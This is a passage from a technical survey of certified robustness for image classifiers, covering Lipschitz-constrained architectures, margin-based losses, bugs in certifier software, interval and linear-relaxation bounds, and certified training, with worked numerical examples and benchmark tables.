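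On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with CURE raised its accuracy under PGD from zero to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. The larger CURE network kept 44.5% accuracy under SPSA, so SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD and showed no sign of gradient masking. Lower curvature therefore accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, but not all.

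Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the departure from linearity over the whole budget. They define

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

and add it to the loss, together with a term for the slope towards the perturbation that attains this maximum. This again requires a search, but a short one is enough. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps produced jagged loss surfaces and 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With two steps and the linearity penalty alone, a network kept 44.50%.

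They also compared fully trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and smooth activations at 8/255:

| Training method | No attack | Weak attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity penalty | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |

Adversarial training ranked first under the weak attack but third under the strong one. Qin and colleagues suggest that even standard adversarial training may involve some masking.

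On ImageNet at 4/255, the linearity penalty with two steps gave 47.0% accuracy under attack, and adversarial training with 30 steps gave 39.7%. Training with the penalty took 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware. At 16/255, both methods kept about 6% accuracy under attack, and the penalised network was much less accurate on unattacked images.

By the definition of γ, the loss at x + δ exceeds ℓ(x) by at most |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x) for any perturbation δ within the budget. This bound could yield a certificate if γ were known exactly. In practice, γ is estimated with a few gradient steps, which may miss the maximum, as PGD may in adversarial training, so the estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold.

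## Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

The penalties described so far flatten a network around its training inputs, but they do not guarantee a limit on its steepness elsewhere. A designer can instead build the network from layers that each magnify differences by at most a known factor. This gives a known bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. A short calculation then turns the scores at any input into a certified radius, without searching for perturbations or running the network again.

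### From a margin to a certified radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores at an input x, y the predicted class and j any other class. Under the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation δ changes the scores by a vector c = F(x + δ) − F(x), and the Lipschitz bound guarantees that ‖c‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The lead of class y over class j changes by c_y − c_j. This is the product of c with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √2. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

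|c_y − c_j| ≤ √2 ‖c‖ ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖

The prediction cannot change as long as this is smaller than the lead over every other class. For a correct prediction, the smallest lead is the margin, which gives

certified radius = margin / (√2 L)

If the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.4 and L = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The divisor is √2 rather than 2 because the scores cannot all change by the maximum amount at once. The smallest change to the scores that produces a tie lowers the first by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35, and its length is √(0.35² + 0.35²), or about 0.49.

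The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for general norms. Under the ℓ∞ norm, both scores can change by the full L‖δ‖ at once, so the divisor becomes 2L. Networks that compute ℓ∞ distances rely on this version. The ℓ2 argument also applies to randomised smoothing, where the amount of noise determines the Lipschitz constant of the transformed scores.

The certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. In the linear example from the first section, the input (3, 4) has a margin of 10 and lies 2 units from the boundary. The Lipschitz constant of the two scores together is about 3.86, so the certified radius is 10/(1.414 × 3.86), or 1.83. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly gives the true distance, because the difference has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and 10/5 = 2. Some certifiers therefore compute a separate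 bound for every pair of classes.

Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary image network, ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning one with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, around a single CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24. Its margin was thirty times smaller, but its decision boundary was more than three times as far from the image. The true difference in distance may be larger, because 0.07 is an upper bound for the ResNet-56 and 0.24 is a lower bound for the 1-Lipschitz network. Because the comparison uses only one image, it does not show how common such a difference is.

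### Why the product of layer constants is too large

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Szegedy and colleagues calculated this product for AlexNet. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W has a constant equal to the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

For an ordinary network, the product is too large to be useful. With AlexNet's bound of roughly 790,000, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 0.000009.

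The product is too large because the layers do not all stretch the same direction by their maximum amount. Suppose that one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together the layers return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard. LipSDP finds tighter bounds by considering all layers jointly. It relies on known limits on the slope of the activation function and solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed that the most accurate of LipSDP's three variants can give false bounds. Their counterexample is a network with two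 hidden neurons that closely follows part of a cosine curve. Its constant is about 1, but that variant accepts bounds arbitrarily close to zero. They used the other variants to train networks with a small or fixed bound, which requires solving a semidefinite program at every Lipschitz update.

Valid Lipschitz bounds do not make an ordinary network certifiable at a useful radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks as vacuous.

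Designers avoid the problem by using orthogonal weight matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, and all its singular values, the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions, equal 1. A chain of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layer constants. There are three main ways to keep the weights orthogonal, or close to it, during training.

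### A penalty for weights that are not orthogonal

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add this penalty to the training loss for every weight matrix:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F

The penalty is zero only when WᵀW = I. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on it, with a suitable step size, replaces every singular value s of W with

s(3 − s²)/2

Repeated steps starting from 0.5 give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. This is the same calculation as the Björck–Bowie iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

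During training, however, each update for the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and running the iteration to convergence after every update would take too long. Parseval training runs only a few steps, so the weights are only approximately orthogonal. The errors accumulate with depth. If each of 50 layers has a largest singular value of 1.01, the bound for the network is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 would overstate the radius by 64%. A valid certificate has to use an upper bound on the norms of the trained weights.

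### Weights that satisfy the constraint by construction

Another approach is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it. If the computed weights have a spectral norm of at most 1 for every θ, ordinary gradient descent on θ cannot violate the constraint. For most such layers, the designer can store the computed weights after training, so the finished network runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

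Spectral normalisation uses the simplest formula, W = θ/‖θ‖. If θ has singular values 4, 2 and 0.4, then W has singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.1. This satisfies the constraint, but W shrinks inputs along two of the three directions, and over many layers this can make the network much flatter than the constraint requires.

Spectral normalisation also needs the norm of θ, which programs usually estimate by running power iteration on θᵀθ and computing ‖θv‖/‖v‖ for the resulting v. θ cannot stretch any vector by more than its norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. For example, a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 1 and the other by 0.9 has norm 1, but starting from v = (1, 1), the estimate is 0.951 at first, 0.962 after one step and 0.999 after ten. A certifier that stopped after one step on 20 such layers would underestimate L by more than half and overstate every certified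 radius by a factor of more than two.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, computes the Frobenius norm of the result, which is never smaller than the result's spectral norm, and takes one square root for each replacement. On the same example, the successive bounds are 1.345, 1.134, 1.046 and 1.011.

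To avoid shrinking any direction, a designer can use a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. The Cayley transform is an example. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and then computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

If A is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Both rows have length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 and they are perpendicular, so W is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by about 53 degrees.

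Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, so the Cayley layer uses a Fourier transform to work in the frequency domain. There, a convolution that wraps around the image's edges becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. The layer makes each of these matrices orthogonal and transforms the result back.

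Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a different formula in the frequency domain:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged, so it preserves length. V can have few columns, which saves memory and time. A single such layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but in the paper's experiments, networks with many of these layers performed about as well as networks with other orthogonal layers, or better.

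The formula also avoids a weakness of two earlier layers, SOC and LOT, which approximate an orthogonal matrix step by step. SOC cuts off an infinite series, and earlier work had noted that the result may not be 1-Lipschitz. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iterations can fail to produce an orthogonal matrix when its parameters start from a commonly used random initialisation, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

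### Optimisation on the orthogonal manifold

The third approach starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the training algorithm so that every update produces another orthogonal matrix. The set of all orthogonal matrices of a given size is a curved surface, or manifold, and a straight gradient step leaves it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Leaving out momentum and step-size scaling, an update works as follows:

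1. Compute the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the weights W.
2. Remove the part of the gradient that points away from the manifold.
3. Write the remaining step as WΔ, where Δ is skew-symmetric.
4. Replace W with W exp(Δ).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix Δ is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of its series are accurate enough. LipNeXt uses I + Δ + ½Δ² when the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05.

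For a rotation of the plane by 0.03 radians, this shortcut lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million, an error that could grow to 1% over 100,000 such steps. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

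This method works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrapped edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one position. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them in each of four directions, and multiplies them by further orthogonal matrices. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without the shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

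LipNeXt borrows parts of its design from transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, but leaves out attention, their central component. An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all items, and the weights depend on products between the items. As a result, standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, in a layer whose parameters are all 1, each item's attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of its products with every item, including itself. If the items are 0, 10 and −10, the output for the first item is 0, and changing that item to a small number t changes its output to about 67t. If the other two items are 100 and −100, the output changes to about 6,667t, and the slope grows without limit as those items get larger.

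Researchers have proposed several Lipschitz versions of attention. One replaces dot products with negative squared distances, but its Lipschitz bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why ReLU wastes slope

A network with orthogonal weights can still shrink differences between inputs if its activation function does. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the gradient of the output gets shorter wherever it passes back through an inactive neuron. Suppose that every weight matrix in a feed-forward network has a spectral norm of at most 1 and that the activation functions act on each value separately, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if the gradient of such a network's output has length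 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear.

The absolute value |x| is a simple example, with slope −1 below zero and 1 above. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the first-layer weights (1, −1) and second-layer weights (1, 1) each have norm √2. Dividing both by √2 reduces each norm to 1, which satisfies the constraint, but the network then outputs |x|/2, which has only half the allowed slope.

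Anil and colleagues propose an activation called GroupSort, which divides the values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. The constrained first layer gives x/√2 and −x/√2, which GroupSort with groups of two rearranges into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. A final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, whose norm is also 1, then gives exactly |x|.

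The difference also appears in trained networks. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. Around the training images, the ReLU network's steepest slope was about 8, while the GroupSort network's was much closer to 10.

Another test used 1-Lipschitz networks trained to give high outputs for real digits and low outputs for generated ones. The difference between the two average outputs has the same upper limit for every network, so a larger difference means that a network makes better use of its allowed slope. With orthogonal weights, the difference was 1.40 for ReLU and 2.16 for GroupSort with pairs. With spectral normalisation, it was 0.95 for ReLU and 1.36 for GroupSort. Orthogonal weights and GroupSort each increased the difference.

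They also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. The proof uses a weight constraint based on the ℓ∞ norm, and they leave open whether the result holds for the spectral-norm constraint that ℓ2 certificates normally use.

ReLU can regain the lost slope in a residual layer, which adds its input to the result of its calculation. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. A layer of the form

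x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1

illustrates why. For a single input value with W = 1 and b = 0, it gives −x when x is positive and x when x is negative, which is −|x|, with the full slope on both sides. The restriction that Anil and colleagues proved therefore depends on how the layers connect, as well as on ReLU. Researchers have not settled the case of several outputs, which a classifier with more than two classes needs.

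LipNeXt uses a simpler activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Sorting pairs is the same as rotating the channels, taking the absolute value of half of them, and rotating again.

### Training for larger margins

A 1-Lipschitz network gives a valid certificate at every input, but the certified radii may be close to zero, so training has to increase the margins. In an ordinary network, training can increase them by scaling up all the scores, which does not move the decision boundary. When the Lipschitz constant is fixed, a larger margin at an input guarantees a larger minimum distance to the boundary.

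The hinge loss sets a target. A correct prediction has a certified radius of at least ε when its margin is at least √2 L ε, so the loss is

max(0, √2 L ε − margin)

At ε = 36/255 and L = 1, the target margin is about 0.2. Increasing a margin beyond this does not reduce the training loss.

Cross-entropy works less well at this scale. With two classes, the loss falls at a rate of 0.33 per unit of margin when the margin is 0.7, and 0.52 when it is −0.1. Training therefore still gives an image that is already safe nearly two-thirds as much weight as one the network gets wrong. Prach and Lampert's version subtracts an offset m from the correct score, divides all scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the loss by t. With m = 0.2 and t = 0.1, the two rates become 0.007 and 0.95, so training concentrates on images whose margin is below the target. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature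 improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

GloRo (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes certification part of the classification task by adding an extra class whose score is the second-highest score plus √2 L ε. With scores of 2.1 and 1.4 and L = 1, the extra class scores 1.6 at ε = 36/255. This is below 2.1, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.6 the extra class has the highest score, 2.25, so the prediction is not certified. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, then rewards predictions that are both correct and certified. EMMA, a later version that LipNeXt uses, adapts the offsets to the rival classes at each input.

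Margins cannot all grow without limit. If two images from different classes are a distance d apart, the regions where their correct predictions are certified cannot overlap, so their radii add up to at most d. Lai and colleagues argue for a similar limit on statistical grounds. Because networks with a small Lipschitz constant can fit only a limited range of patterns, their average margin loss has a lower bound, particularly on large datasets.

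They therefore object to certificate regularisation, an earlier method that rewards every additional unit of margin equally. Their logit annealing loss is

−T (1 − p)^β log p

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset and dividing by a temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β makes the loss fade for images with large margins. With β = 2, for example, it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99.

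On CIFAR-100, logit annealing increased the median certified radius to 0.284, compared with 0.258 for cross-entropy and 0.275 with certificate regularisation. The radii also varied less than with certificate regularisation. The benefit depends on the dataset and the radius. On ImageNet, logit annealing raised an existing network's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the certified accuracy of Lai and colleagues' larger network at radius 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%.

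### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most results for these networks use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14 when colour values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation this small could change a single colour value by 36 of the 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a level each.

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from their reflection layers and trained with logit annealing. Every network in the table was trained only on the original training images.

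| Dataset | Network | Parameters | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
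| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

LipNeXt and BRONet models of similar size perform similarly on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, so much of LipNeXt's advantage there comes from using larger models. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with additional generated images, reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

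The choice of radius affects which method looks best. AOL, an older network with nearly orthogonal layers, certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, more than any network in the table, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for a radius of 1, about seven times larger than 36/255. Their two-billion-parameter network had 41.0% ordinary and 22.4% certified accuracy. An earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters had 18.8% ordinary and 14.2% certified accuracy.

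Larger networks had previously brought little improvement, but making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% in tests on 400 ImageNet classes. Adding layers helped less, and not at all beyond 64 layers. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters also trained faster than the much smaller BRONet, whose Fourier transforms require slower arithmetic. On eight H100 processors, each pass through ImageNet took LipNeXt 8.9 minutes and BRONet 10.5.

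### False certificates from faulty software

A proof about Lipschitz constants protects a user only if the software computes the constants and applies the proof correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults in GloRo's published code that an attacker could exploit.

One fault in GloRo's code was in its power iteration. At each step, the code rescales the vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length, plus a billionth to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are very small, this addition is large compared with the true length, and the estimated norm becomes too low. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without any defence, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The changes cancel out, so the network stays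 just as vulnerable. GloRo's code still reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

Another fault was that when all scores were equal, the code certified the input at any radius. Such an input is on the decision boundary, so its certified radius should be zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for one by gradient descent. The third fault came from rounding, which made the code calculate a Lipschitz constant of zero for weights around 10⁻³⁸ and so certify every prediction at every radius.

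Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematically that a program meets its specification. Their program uses Gram iteration instead of power iteration, and exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, this safer calculation certified 95.74% of predictions at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's code. Their attacks left 97.46% of predictions unchanged, so the share that is truly robust lies between 95.74% and 97.46%.

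The certifier's main drawbacks are its computing time and its restriction to fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, although certifying each prediction then took only about 8 milliseconds. The CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of just 57.7%, and a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141.

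Even this proof assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers, whereas real networks round at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that makes this assumption. It also shows that an attacker who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. The paper presents a certifier that accounts for rounding both in the network and in its own calculations. Accounting for rounding loses relatively few certificates.

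Rounding matters more as designers train larger networks with less precise arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues point out that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not only on the final certification step.

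## Guarantees when every input value may change a little

Under an ℓ∞ bound of ε, every pixel of an image, or every sample of a signal, can change by up to ε at once. An ℓ2 certificate covers such a change only if its radius is large. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 0.43, three times the usual test radius of 36/255. Changing them by 8/255 gives 1.74. For ℓ∞ guarantees, researchers therefore usually compute the ranges of a network's values directly, or build the network from parts that are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

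### Pushing an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, begins with the range from x − ε to x + ε for every input value. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value a neuron can take. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns ranges with centres c and half-widths r into ranges with

centres Wc + b and half-widths |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

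Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and a single output, the margin:

- a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ = ReLU(a₁) and h₂ = ReLU(a₂)
- margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

The input is (1, 1) and the budget is 0.5.

| Quantity | Without perturbation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| a₁ | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| a₂ | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| h₁ | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Margin | 1.3 | −0.7 to 2.3 |

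IBP's lower bound on the margin is negative, so IBP cannot certify the prediction. Yet the prediction is safe, because the smallest margin any allowed input produces is 0.3. The interval is too wide because IBP bounds h₁ and h₂ separately and then combines the worst value of each. No input gives both h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, since the first requires both inputs to be 0.5 and the second requires x₁ to be 1.5.

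This error grows with depth. For example, a layer that outputs (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 is orthogonal, so it would be ideal for an ℓ2 certificate. Applying it twice returns the original input, but each application widens the intervals by a factor of √2. After 20 such layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN and related methods track how each neuron depends on the inputs. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, so the bound on the output is a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to minimise over the allowed input changes.

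In the example, a₁ is always positive, so h₁ = a₁ exactly. The range of a₂ includes zero, which makes that neuron "unstable". Between −1 and 1, ReLU(a₂) never rises above the line (a₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this line for h₂ gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − 0.7 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.2

The minimum is at (0.5, 0.5), where the bound is −0.2. This is better than −0.7 but still not enough for a certificate.

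If h₂ had a positive weight, the calculation would need a line below ReLU instead. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and α-CROWN, a later version, searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent.

Changing the slope does not help in the example, because (a₂ + 1)/2 is already the tightest straight line above this ReLU. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) notes that even the most accurate relaxation that treats neurons one at a time cannot give exact bounds for every ReLU network, and proves that this is also true of relaxations that treat several neurons jointly. Exact bounds become possible if one adds suitable neurons to the network or divides the input region into parts.

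### Complete verification by branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases. For the unstable neuron in the example there are two:

- If a₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = a₂ and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.3.
- If a₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is also at least 0.3.

Both bounds are positive, so the prediction is certified. For this network and input, IBP can certify budgets below 0.325, linear relaxation can certify budgets below 0.433, and branch and bound can certify every budget below the true limit of 0.65.

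In a larger network, the verifier first computes a quick bound. If the bound doesn't prove robustness and an attack finds no counterexample, the verifier splits an unstable neuron into two cases and bounds each one. The procedure is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. However, each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵.

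Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes logical AND, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) computes logical OR. With extra neurons to exclude values in between, checking whether some allowed input changes the prediction can amount to checking whether a logical formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, which is good reason to expect that none exists. The theorem concerns the worst case, and some networks are much easier to verify than others.

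The strongest current verifiers combine linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN came first. The β refers to a technique for including the condition that defines each case, such as a₂ ≥ 0, in the linear bound. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems in the main track and gave only one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 such answers. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

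### Training on the bound

Verification often fails on networks that were not trained with verification in mind. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports on a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially against perturbations of up to 2/255. The network kept 73.26% accuracy under Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, but branch and bound, with up to ten minutes per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

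Certified training uses the verifier's bound to compute the lowest possible margin against each rival class, then evaluates the loss at those margins. With two classes, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which in the example is 0.24 for the unperturbed input, 0.55 for the true worst case and 1.10 for the interval bound. Unlike adversarial training, certified training therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

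Training can reduce this upper bound by moving the decision boundary further away or by finding weights that give tighter intervals. Restricting the weights this way lowers ordinary accuracy. Training is also unstable at first. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced IBP training in 2018, raised the budget gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the bound.

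### Why loose intervals often train better networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with IBP often gives networks with higher certified robustness than training with CROWN or DeepZ. This is surprising because these two relaxations are usually tighter than IBP, and linear relaxation certifies more inputs than IBP on an ordinary network.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations. In the first, Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. For example, a common version of CROWN gives the lower line of an unstable neuron a slope of 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the bound jump, and the gradient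 doesn't account for that jump. IBP bounds change continuously with the weights.

Mao and colleagues emphasise that IBP training, unlike training with other relaxations, produces networks for which interval bounds are comparatively tight. Comparing the bounds on an ordinary network therefore does little to predict how tight each will be after training.

These explanations are compatible, and the first has some support. De Palma cites 2025 work by Balauca and colleagues that smooths the loss with Gaussian noise to make training with tight relaxations practical.

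Poor tuning also exaggerated the puzzle. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran 300 trials per method and benchmark to find better training settings. They found that the advantage of loose intervals depends on the budget. One method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the inner layers and linear relaxation for the output. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its best certified accuracy rose from 57.11% to 60.94%, while IBP stayed at 55.99%. At 8/255, IBP remained slightly ahead, with 35.35% against 34.41%. The best settings for CROWN-IBP kept more of the linear relaxation until the end of training at 2/255, but almost none of it at 8/255.

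### Mixing the bound with adversarial examples

Recent methods accept a less strict training loss in return for better accuracy. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average:

α × (loss at the interval bound) + (1 − α) × (loss at an adversarial example)

In De Palma's experiments, the weight α was 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. Even such a small weight matters, because a deep network's interval loss can be far larger than its loss on any real input. When Melis and colleagues lowered the corresponding weight in their own method, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then fell sharply.

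SABR instead computes intervals over a small box containing an adversarial example. In the two-input network, suppose an attack finds the worst-case input (0.5, 0.5), at a corner of the budget. A box a fifth as wide as the full budget, placed inside that corner, is centred on (0.6, 0.6). IBP computes a lowest margin of 0.1 for this box, compared with −0.7 for the full budget.

Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from running a complete verifier on the trained network.

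The two newest methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the certified network to reproduce the teacher's internal values just before its last layer. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, instead compares the networks' predictions, with a loss that combines the interval term and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and the certified network's on the perturbed one. As with label smoothing, this divergence is lowest at a finite gap between the scores, whereas the loss in ordinary adversarial training keeps falling as the gap grows.

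### Neurons that measure ℓ∞ distance

A different approach avoids intervals by changing what a neuron computes. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) proposes neurons with the output

‖x − w‖∞ + b

where w is a point that the neuron learns and b an offset. If w is (0.5, 0.5) and the input is (0.2, 0.9), the distance is 0.4. Raising both input values by 0.1 increases it to 0.5. A linear neuron with weights of 1 would change by 0.2, and with 3,072 inputs by 307. The distance neuron changes by at most 0.1 however many inputs it has, because the distance to a fixed point can never change by more than the input moves.

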